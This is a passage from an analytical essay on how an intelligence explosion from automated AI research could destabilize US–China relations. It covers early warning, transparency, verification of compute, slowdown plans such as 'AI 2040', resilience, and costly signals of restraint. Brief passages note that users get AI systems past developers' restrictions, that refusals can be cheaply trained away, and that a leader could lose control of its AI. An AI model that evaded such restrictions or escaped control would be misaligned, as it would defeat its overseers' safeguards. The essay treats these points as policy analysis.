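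Analysts could test whether outsiders can tell how much of a laboratory's research is automated. Before Anthropic next publishes the share of its research that AI does with little supervision, outside teams could record their own estimates, using only the kind of information that a foreign intelligence service might collect. If the estimates were repeatedly close to the published figure, that would be good evidence that outsiders can tell. If they were scattered between 20 and 80 percent, a government would have little reason to trust its own estimate for a laboratory that published nothing. Intelligence agencies could run the same test in secret with better sources.

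The signs should also not appear when nothing dangerous is happening. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers’ Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named the milestones that would most change their minds. Of the 22 transcripts that discuss the question, eight mention coding ability, and one participant wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, yet in August 2026 Fist and colleagues still found conflicting evidence on whether progress had sped up. A government that had chosen coding as its red line would already have seen it crossed, without knowing whether this was a false alarm or an early warning.

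Two interviewees pointed to a sign that outsiders might notice, a company keeping its best models to itself for a competitive edge in research. But a company might also hold a model back because it was unsafe or too expensive to run. To judge how useful the sign is, analysts would have to count how often companies delay releases for those other reasons.

It is also uncertain how well a leader could hide its progress. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, argues that it is at least plausible that companies would want to keep an explosion secret if it could produce extremely powerful AI within months. It also considers the objections that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, and that companies might need to serve their latest models to customers to train better ones. If companies did depend on customers in this way, a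 rival could follow much of their progress by using their products, but this would not work if internal models kept improving without being released.

Finally, a rival has to recognise the speed-up early enough to curb it. Historical data could help estimate how long recognition takes. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index almost doubled from about April 2024, and analysts could look up when outsiders first recognised the change with confidence. If outsiders needed six months, a rival that took as long to notice a doubled pace on the 17-month path would have less than two months left before progress was ten times as fast as at the start.

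## Whether openness, even progress or resilience could make automated research stabilizing

An early warning helps keep the peace only if the government that receives it has a better option than attacking. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on a state's AI development. The state can protect its laboratories and data centres so that an attack would achieve little, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they prefer peace.

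Mueller sees two problems with deterring sabotage by threatening retaliation, though this may look like the cheapest option to a country that already has strong armed forces. First, threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept that damage if it set the leader back more. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which a rival might not believe if the sabotage was small. Second, a saboteur that expects to stay hidden has little to fear from retaliation. MAIM also relies on a threat, but the trailing state makes it.

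The approaches can conflict. A state cannot maximize its protection and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. If it shares technology, its rivals may become less suspicious but better equipped to attack. The best place for a data centre also depends on the approach. Mueller notes that putting a target near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable, whereas proponents of MAIM want data centres far from cities.

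### Faster progress in plain view

Sarah Kreps, Fuhrmann's co-author on the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in the same collection that the period leading up to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to defend itself make others feel less secure. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and arms in response. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

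AI makes the dilemma worse because much of its progress is in code and data that outsiders cannot see. Kreps argues that the longer this "pre-AGI zone" lasts, the more likely governments are to misjudge each other. If progress is quick and visible, they can form accurate expectations sooner. She also thinks AGI could help, for example by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies could run their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them, so that rivals would start from similar forecasts.

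Her argument assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and similar signals, even if the designs and data stay private. It also assumes that full AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2055, 15 to 30 years after she wrote in September 2025, although systems with some of its properties might come sooner.

The second assumption now looks much too slow. Miles Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He was too early on some details, such as expecting AI to be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025. Chan and colleagues report that in September 2026 GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete. But they also calculate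 that on recent trends AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, which is far closer to Brundage's schedule than to Kreps's.

An earlier arrival shortens the ambiguous period, as Kreps wanted, without any government having to speed things up. But it leaves much less time to set up the shared simulators and testing methods that were supposed to make speed safe. The transparency she assumed is also not a good fit for automated research, because published tests reveal little about the models a laboratory keeps private.

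Whether faster progress helps, even in principle, depends on how it affects the monthly risk. Suppose that governments have a 0.1 percent chance each month of starting a war by misjudging each other. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 21 percent. Progress four times as fast would shorten that period to five years and, if the monthly risk stayed the same, cut the total to about 6 percent. But if the faster pace also made such mistakes four times as likely, the monthly risk would be 0.4 percent and the five-year total would again be about 21 percent. Kreps's argument works if the monthly risk rises by less than the pace does.

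Brundage gives reasons to expect it to rise a lot. He thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. A few years ago they sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. The three leading American developers state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also worries about a flash war, in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for one.

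Speed also makes the commitment problem worse. Transparency does not solve this problem, because the declining state in Fearon's model fights even though it can see exactly how power is shifting. Kreps's proposal is therefore better suited to preventing wars that start through misjudgement than wars that start because a government has judged its prospects correctly.

Showing a rival that it is losing could calm or alarm it, depending on what it believed before. In the earlier illustration, fighting now was worth 2 to the trailing state. Peace was worth at most 2.62 if its position was slipping slightly, and 1 if its position was about to collapse. If the state cannot tell which is happening and puts the chance of collapse at 10 percent, peace is worth up to 0.9 × 2.62 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.46, so it does not fight, even if a collapse is coming. It would fight if it knew that a collapse was coming.

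Suppose instead that the state puts the chance of collapse at 50 percent. Peace is worth at most 1.81, so the state fights every time, and half of these wars are mistakes that openness would prevent. The state switches from peace to war when it thinks a collapse is about 38 percent likely. Openness therefore reassures a rival that overestimates the danger, but it can provoke one that underestimates it. IAPS reports that influential people in China doubt that current AI will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese officials share that doubt, clear evidence of an American intelligence explosion would push them toward war.

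One reason to establish openness early is that a leader has less incentive to start a runaway project if it knows its rivals will see it, as Debs and Monteiro found for secret weapons programmes. Once such a project is under way, rivals mostly learn from disclosure how little time they have.

The hope that AGI would improve governments' forecasts is weaker. Mueller thinks decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors affect them and there are so few past cases to learn from. Better forecasts could also do harm. If a trailing state learned from an accurate simulation that it would soon be at the leader's mercy, it would have a stronger argument for attacking.

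Faster progress would shorten the interference window, when a trailing state can still disrupt the leader's project, but that state would have to decide sooner whether to do so. Openness about methods does more to close the exploitation window, when the leader can use its advantage before others catch up, because rivals could copy the methods. The leader therefore has an obvious reason to be less open than Kreps assumes, and she acknowledges that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress and its rival does not.

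### What laboratories could report

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require leading companies to report on automated research. To show how likely an intelligence explosion is, a company would disclose how it divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. This would help settle whether a shortage of experiments would stall the feedback loop. To show whether an explosion had begun, the company would report how much of its research was done by AI and how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient. It would also describe how it supervises its internal AI systems and report any incidents.

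They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. They say existing reporting laws either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify what companies must report.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, also suggests who should collect its 14 measures. Companies could track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. Governments could collect more sensitive figures in confidence, including how companies divide their computing power. Outside researchers could begin with staff numbers and the use of computing power, which they can partly estimate from public sources. No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so the paper recommends reading them together. For example, AI making more of the high-stakes decisions while people find more defects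 in its work would be more worrying than either change alone.

These proposals would mostly inform a company's own government and its auditors. That could help the American government slow a dangerous project, but it would do little to reassure China, whose officials would know that Washington had better information than they did. A warning that reached only the leading country might encourage it to protect its laboratories and continue. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries agree on norms for reporting early-warning signs, but states would still have to decide which figures they were willing to share.

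One compromise is to publish a combined figure for a whole industry, which protects trade secrets. But an average can hide the runaway project that a rival is looking for. Suppose five companies of equal size have each automated 26 percent of their research. If one reaches 95 percent and the others stay where they are, the industry average rises to only about 40 percent. A rival could easily mistake that one company's jump for steady progress at all five.

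Routine reporting would still make a refusal to report more informative. In the earlier example, a laboratory's refusal to admit inspectors raised the estimated chance of a runaway project only from 10 to 12.5 percent, because most harmless projects would refuse too. If reporting became normal, and only 10 percent of harmless projects refused to report while 90 percent of runaway ones did, a refusal would raise the estimate from 10 to 50 percent. A runaway project would then be more likely to submit a false report than none, so a rival would want a way to check the figures.

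### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, large data centres are hard to hide, and a chip can carry out only so many calculations per second. Brundage therefore proposes that each country account for how it has used its computing power. Inspectors would try to reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. He acknowledges that a country may control computers in someone else's territory, and that new algorithms let it do more with the same chips. He also doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a data centre was doing authorised work.

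*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of technical and human checks, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that encourage whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. The report focuses on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and some of the technology it relies on does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested.

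These methods suit some questions about automated research better than others.

| What a rival would want to know | How inspectors might find out | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | Manufacturers' records and site visits | Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad |
| Whether a laboratory has carried out a large training run | Records from chips or attached monitors | Improvements made after training |
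| Whether AI systems are doing research | Interviews, staff time records and samples of the work | Research that resembles ordinary programming |
| Whether someone has found a much better algorithm | Whistleblowers and internal documents | An idea that only a few people know |

The third question matters most for an intelligence explosion. An AI system that writes code for a customer and one that writes code for its own successor may use the same chips in much the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably have to examine the code or the instructions behind it, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose secrets a rival could exploit.

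Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring distinct hardware. This could reduce some suspicions, but it would not help much with automated research, which can happen in a purely commercial laboratory and still change the military balance.

Even a small amount of dark compute could matter. At the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, one leading developer could run the equivalent of two million top researchers. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of its computers, the other 1 percent could still run the equivalent of 20,000. These hidden researchers would have few chips left for experiments, so the danger again depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

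Good verification would reduce attacks on leaders that had no runaway project. It would not close the interference window, because a trailing state that received a true alarm would still have to choose whether to interfere, only with less doubt about what was happening. To change that choice, states would have to limit what the leader could do.

### Limiting the pace

Chan and colleagues list a cap on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period among the options for governments. Such a cap addresses the commitment problem directly, because a slower shift in power leaves time to renegotiate. If the 35-point fall in the earlier example were spread evenly over four periods, each drop would be less than 9 points. That is below the 11-point threshold that Powell's rule gives if war would destroy 10 percent of the prize.

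A limit on the size of training runs would be the easiest limit to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China set such limits and verify them by tracking chips. But a software intelligence explosion might not need larger training runs, so the proposed agreement would also restrict dangerous research, which is much harder to monitor.

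The most detailed scheme is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, research on aligning and controlling AI would continue during the slowdown.

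Each country would regulate its own companies but could check what the others were doing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post summarising the plan, reports that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

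The plan also tries to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had built since signing it. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is to put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war. Plan A would deliberately keep the interference window open, which would give a trailing state less reason to stop its rival now because it would know it could still do so later.

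This would be stabilizing only if each side's switch kept working after the other side had used its own. Otherwise, the first side to use its switch would disable its rival's computers and keep its own, so both would have a reason to act early. A switch that survives is equivalent to a secure second strike. Hacking would be the obvious danger, since a government that found a way to disable its rival's switch might think it could break the deal safely.

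Destroying chips also does not erase what people have learned. If software became 50 times as efficient during a slowdown, the old computers could do 50 times as much as when the deal began. Plan A partly addresses this by making research transparent, so that both sides would have the new methods. If the deal collapsed, the balance between them might survive, even though the world would be closer to superintelligence.

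### Would level rivals be less afraid?

Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that Plan A would let other companies and countries nearly catch up to the frontier. This would close most of the exploitation window, because nobody would have a large advantage to use. It would also remove the trailing state's main grievance, that it was about to fall permanently behind.

But equality did not make the multiple-warhead missile forces in the opening example stable, because whichever side fired first won. Suppose that two states are level in AI, and one secretly breaks the limit and works at ten times today's pace for three months while the other continues at today's pace. The first state is then ahead by 27 months of progress at today's pace. If automated research could only double the pace, the same cheating would put it three months ahead. Keeping rivals level makes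 them safer when cheating would bring small gains or when others would notice it quickly. If cheating could bring a decisive lead before anyone noticed, equality would give every participant a chance to win by breaking the deal.

A long slowdown could raise the reward for cheating. Countries might continue to build chips and improve their automated researchers while holding back the most dangerous work, so a state that abandoned the limits in the tenth year could move faster than one that did so in the first. The risk that someone cheats also grows with the number of participants. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of abandoning the limits, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 18 percent with two participants and 63 percent with ten. Having more countries near the frontier would make a monopoly less likely to last, but it would give inspectors many more places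 to watch.

The forum summary reports that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. That is plausible if the transparent projects use their computers fully. The stricter the limits on their research, the smaller the secret project that could defeat those limits. If the transparent projects could use only a hundredth of their capacity for frontier research, a hidden project with 1 percent of the world's computing power could match all of them together, and it could also read their published results.

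Friedman makes a more basic objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which is that monitoring may reveal that a state has broken a rule but gives no state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. The parties would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

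Shared danger could provide part of the missing reason to keep a deal that limits AI research. In the RAND game model in which the United States and China choose mutual sabotage, the conditions for cooperation appear once the model includes growing risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. A government has less to gain from breaking the deal if it fears its own AI as well as its rival's. Limits therefore have a better chance after a serious accident, and a worse chance if one side becomes confident that it can control its own AI.

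Brundage suggests graduated penalties for a state that still wanted to cheat. They would start with restrictions on chips and trade and include remote switches to disable hardware. In extreme cases, a coalition would threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the coalition would be enforcing standards that everyone knew in advance. That would make surprise attacks less likely, but bombing a nuclear power to enforce a treaty could start the same war as a preemptive strike.

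### Riding out an attack

One advantage of resilience is that a state can start building it without anyone else's agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive attacks and prepare to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

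The argument for resilience is modelled on the secure second strike of the Cold War, a force that could survive an attack and still retaliate. A country would have less reason to rush when it suspected sabotage if it could lose several data centres and continue its work. It would also have less reason to attack a rival's laboratory if it could neutralise, within months, a surprising new weapon that the laboratory might invent.

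According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the strategy, the plan includes duplicating and dispersing AI infrastructure, a new agency to respond to threats, and an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. The reviewer finds it inconsistent to doubt that anyone could tell when a rival was approaching AGI while relying on spies to spot new AI weapons in time. This inconsistency is less serious for missile shields and ocean sensors, because a rival might see them being built, but it is a real problem for cyberweapons, which may give no sign of their existence before use.

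Dispersal already gives the United States some protection. Mueller thinks the size and variety of its AI industry make it hard to attack effectively, and Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Further protection would be expensive. Mueller points out that a state must pay for defences in advance, that an attacker can attack whichever weak point remains, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. The more a government values reaching AGI first, the less willing it will be to accept delays for protection from attack.

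Protecting the leader's laboratories could also frighten its rival. The blog review suggests that Beijing might interpret hardened facilities as preparation for a technological breakout. Each side could accept that the other's submarines were safe from attack because their main use was to retaliate, but hardening a laboratory that automates research protects the very project that the trailing state fears might one day disarm it.

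The earlier calculation for strikes shows that hardening is most dangerous before it is finished. A strike made sense only if its chance of success, multiplied by the chance that waiting would end in subjugation, was greater than the risk that it would start a nuclear war. Suppose an alarmed government puts the chance of subjugation at 50 percent and the risk of nuclear war at 10 percent. If a strike has a 40 percent chance of success, the product is 20 percent, which is greater than the risk of war, so the government attacks. Once hardening has cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the product is only 5 percent, and the government holds back. It therefore has a reason to strike before the defences are finished. A less alarmed government that put the chance of subjugation at 12.5 percent would not strike either before or after hardening.

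A leader can lower this danger by starting with measures that work quickly. Storing copies of its models in several places would take far less time than building underground data centres, and would almost immediately limit the damage a strike could do. It would also make the models easier to steal, but some leaders might accept that risk, since a rival that can steal the models has less need to bomb them. Starting early also helps, because a rival that does not yet expect a decisive lead has little reason to strike before construction is finished.

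The leader's own resilience would therefore mainly close the exposure window, in which an attack could still wreck its project, but it would also narrow its rival's interference window. Resilience in the trailing country would be more clearly calming. If that country's nuclear forces could survive anything the leader invented, and its power grid and computer networks could withstand an AI-enabled attack, the leader would have little to gain from a temporary advantage. This would close the exploitation window without making the leader more dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, but its logic applies at least as well to whichever country is behind.

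The trailing state might no longer be able to afford the nuclear deterrent that protects it. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* starts from an estimate that each dollar an attacker spends on missiles forces a defender to spend ten. It suggests that if AI automated most of the work of designing and building interceptors, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while a rival's missile still cost $1 million, and the leader could then afford missile defence. The cost of defence would have to fall roughly a hundredfold for this to happen. The trailing state could respond with cheap decoys, but it would not feel secure for long if it had to rebuild its deterrent every time the leader made defence cheaper.

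Mazarr's version of the idea, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that this sort of shock is unlikely. It combines resilience with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and mutual promises of restraint. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", with fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others, so that neither side ever faces a comprehensive disadvantage. He thinks leaders will be able to see this and will be calmer as a result.

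If he is right, resilience could be enough, because each new threat would arrive slowly enough for the other side to adapt. A paper from RAND goes further and argues that a country that loses the initial sprint could overtake the winner later if it manages the disruption from AI better. But the blog review points out that an AI system, unlike a nuclear arsenal, might improve itself. On the 17-month path calculated earlier, a three-year hardening programme would finish long after research had reached ten times its starting pace. A summary on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page makes a similar point about AGI in general, that nuclear strategists had time to adapt, while governments may now have to build safeguards before they know which ones they need.

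## Whether a leading state could promise not to use its advantage

Resilience would help a trailing state survive if the leader turned hostile. The trailing state would also have less to fear if it believed the leader's promise not to turn hostile. The commitment problem in Fearon's and Powell's models arises because no believable promise is available. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make one. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if the United States gains AI that would let it do so easily. They call destroying a rival's independence in this way "trampling".

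A leader could keep this promise and still dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. Restraint therefore addresses the fear of conquest better than the fear of a bad peace that Fearon's model describes. Some Americans might still think the promise concedes too much. Patell and Guest reply that a war with a near equal would do the United States great harm even if it won, so a lower risk of war is worth more to it than the freedom it would give up. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

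### Why a rival might not believe an honest promise

Even a sincere government may fail to convince others that it would keep its promise. One reason is the power shift problem: a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a state with powerful AI. Suppose the United States left $1 trillion with a neutral country and agreed to lose it if it attacked. That is about 3 percent of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same sum would be 0.3 percent, and the prize for attacking would be lasting dominance. Other governments could not add much to the penalty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that an agreement works only if breaking it brings a serious penalty, and that most of the penalty comes from other countries shunning the offender. Shunning might do little harm to a state with a decisive advantage.

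Leaders and their aims also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An election can bring in a president with different ambitions, and the same president may think differently once dominance is within reach. Past behaviour is a poor guide because no government has ever held this much power, so a rival may assume the leading state would break its promise.

### Four kinds of costly signal

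Because anyone can make a promise, political scientists look for costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would lose too much by taking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added installment and reducible costs to the two kinds already known, and Patell and Guest apply all four to restraint.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that it could not break without harming its reputation |
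| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Leaving money or computer chips with a third party |

Most of this theory concerns threats, where a state wants to show it is ready to fight. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but saves lives if the state goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea so that the state recovers its costs by not attacking.

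A public pledge binds a leader only if somebody would punish the leader for breaking it. American voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. A reputation for restraint would make a pledge not to dominate others more believable, but recent American policy has done little to build one. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* says that overseas raids and threats of land grabs marked the first year of Trump's second administration. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has also announced its intention to pursue "global AI dominance".

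Experiments suggest that costly signals can work. Quek found that all four kinds could make a state more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested tying hands and sunk costs on members of Israel's parliament. Both affected how the politicians judged a state's resolve, but how credible they found the signals depended on their views of foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. A pledge that reassured one Chinese leader might therefore not reassure another. The Israeli experiment tested signals of resolve, though, and it is probably harder for a state to show that it will hold back once nobody can stop it.

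### What the formal model proves

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game in their appendices. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Dominating the rival benefits only an aggressive leader, and being dominated is worse for the rival than war.

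As an invented example, suppose that each side loses 2 points in a preventive war and that an aggressive leader gains 10 from domination. If the penalty for breaking a pledge were 6, an aggressive leader would make the pledge to avoid a war, then break it for a net gain of 4. If the penalty were 12, even an aggressive leader would keep the pledge. Patell and Guest prove that both kinds of leader will make a pledge and keep it only if the penalty is at least as large as the aggressive leader's gain from domination. Such a pledge protects the rival because the penalty would deter either kind of leader from breaking it. The rival still can't tell which kind it faces, since both make the pledge.

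In this model, sunk costs cannot show that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid losing 2 in a war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 12, because it would avoid the war and then gain 10 from domination. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs work like a pledge if the leader would forfeit at least as much as it would gain by attacking.

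A pledge or a reducible cost would reveal an aggressive leader in one case. If the leader were so worried about its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty in the example were at least 12, it would refuse to make the pledge, and the refusal would show that it was aggressive.

In the last appendix, a restrained leader may turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. The rival holds back only if the chance of this is at most its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 2 and 20, the limit is 10 percent. A 3 percent chance each year would add up to more than that in the fourth year.

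This limit matters only when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive leader, a qualification missing from the appendix. A leader that would lose 12 by taking a prize worth 10 has no reason to take it, even if its aims have changed. A large enough penalty would therefore solve both problems, unless a later leader valued domination more than anyone had allowed for, but a penalty that large is hard to find.

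### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, or at least extremely difficult. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, such as the ability to design revolutionary weapons, or AI that had these abilities but always refused to use them to trample another country, whoever gave the order. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would no longer need to worry about American intentions.

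Nobody knows how to build AI this reliable. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A system that is good at science in general may also produce dangerous inventions, which people could then use without the AI's help. A rule broad enough to prevent this might block a lot of useful research. The rival would also need to know that the leading state had no secret systems without the guarantee.

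Automated AI research creates a further problem, because an AI system that would never help trample another country might still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may work only on successors with the same guarantee. Every generation would have to inherit the rule intact. If each had a 95 percent chance of doing so, the rule would have only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten generations, which a fast feedback loop could produce quickly. The rule would also make it harder for people to change an AI system's goals if those goals proved dangerous, and others could use the same technique to lock in much worse principles.

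### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no breakthrough. Private diplomatic assurances prove little because a state can give them without meaning them, but regular meetings would help American officials judge whether a rival was becoming alarmed. Each meeting would also give the rival new evidence about whether American aims had changed.

AI developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave, and train the systems to follow them. A specification could include a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué it issued with China in 1972. But officials might use a version of the model without the rule. To make this harder, the government could limit access to such versions, audit their use and require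 a public process for changing the specification. Controls built into chips might eventually stop AI systems from gaining especially threatening abilities, but could take several years to develop.

The government could also appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, and let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. A 2014 bill would have required this, but only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a disarming strike by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Congress did not pass that bill or either of the two later ones that Patell and Guest cite. Current law allows a president to keep covert operations from most of Congress, perhaps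 indefinitely.

Any one of these measures would be weak, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. Some could backfire. For example, a rival might take strict new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. If China took the lead, it would find the institutional measures harder to copy, because its legislature and courts do little to constrain its leaders.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

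The more speculative proposals would make the promise harder to break or increase the penalty for breaking it. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it attacked. If the United States got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips in a country that the United States does not control, much as the AI Futures Project's Plan A would place American data centres in Mongolia. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host country could seize or destroy them if it did not.

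The leader might try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. A more basic weakness is that the leader may need the chips less after using them. If it had already designed a decisive weapon with them, it might be willing to lose them. Patell and Guest also suggest a deposit of things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to believe that these would restrain a government intent on conquest.

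Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, for example, or fire only after an enemy attack. The first limit is simpler, because the missile only needs to track its location. The second requires the missile to detect an attack, which its owner might fake to unlock it. An enemy could also jam the signal that an attack was under way, leaving the owner defenceless. The rival would have to inspect the weapons and be sure that the leader had few others. Even then, active shields would reassure the rival only if they left it able to retaliate. A perfect missile defence would fire only when someone attacked, yet it would still take away the rival's nuclear deterrent.

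Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by destroying or locking something the attacker needs. For example, a switch might cut the power to American military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. The leading state could avoid the penalty by building new systems without a switch, and a rival could shut down working systems by forging evidence of a strike. A human override would protect against false alarms, but an aggressive leading state could use it to escape the penalty.

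Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to enforce it.

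All three mechanisms would require a country to hand over part of its sovereignty. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to this today, and they are not sure that it should.

### How much reassurance would be enough

The formal model assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would be less sure of this, so a much weaker promise might be enough to prevent a war.

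In the earlier illustration, a rival saw a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the leader would get it. Suppose the rival also sees a 40 percent chance that the leader would then use the advantage against it. The chance of subjugation is then 10 percent. If a package of restraint measures cuts the chance that the leader would use its advantage from 40 to 10 percent, the chance of subjugation drops to 2.5 percent.

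The table uses the earlier rule for strikes, in which the highest acceptable risk of nuclear war is the strike's chance of success multiplied by the chance of subjugation. The chance of success is again assumed to be 40 percent.

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | Chance that it would use it against the rival | Chance of subjugation | Highest nuclear risk the rival would accept |
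|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40%, without the promise | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 10%, with the promise | 2.5% | 1% |
| 100% | 40%, without the promise | 40% | 16% |
| 100% | 10%, with the promise | 10% | 4% |

The promise could greatly reduce the rival's fear even if the rival did not fully trust the leader. The table also shows that if the promise backfired by convincing the rival that a decisive advantage was certain, the rival's fear would be no higher than before. This assumes that the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would use its advantage stays at 10 percent. That assumption is least likely to hold when an intelligence explosion is plainly under way and the leader's aims may be changing.

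Other beliefs could also reassure the rival. If it accepted Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the first figure in the calculation would be lower. A rival that expected to catch up would need the promise to last only until it did.

A promise about intentions doesn't address the other danger IAPS raises, that the leader loses control of its AI. If the promise cut the rival's estimate of the risk that the leader would use its advantage by three-quarters, from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, and the rival put the risk of lost control at 5 percent, its estimate of the total risk would fall only by half, from about 15 percent to 7.5 percent. To reduce it further, the leader would have to show that its AI was safe and its aims peaceful.

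### Promises from both sides

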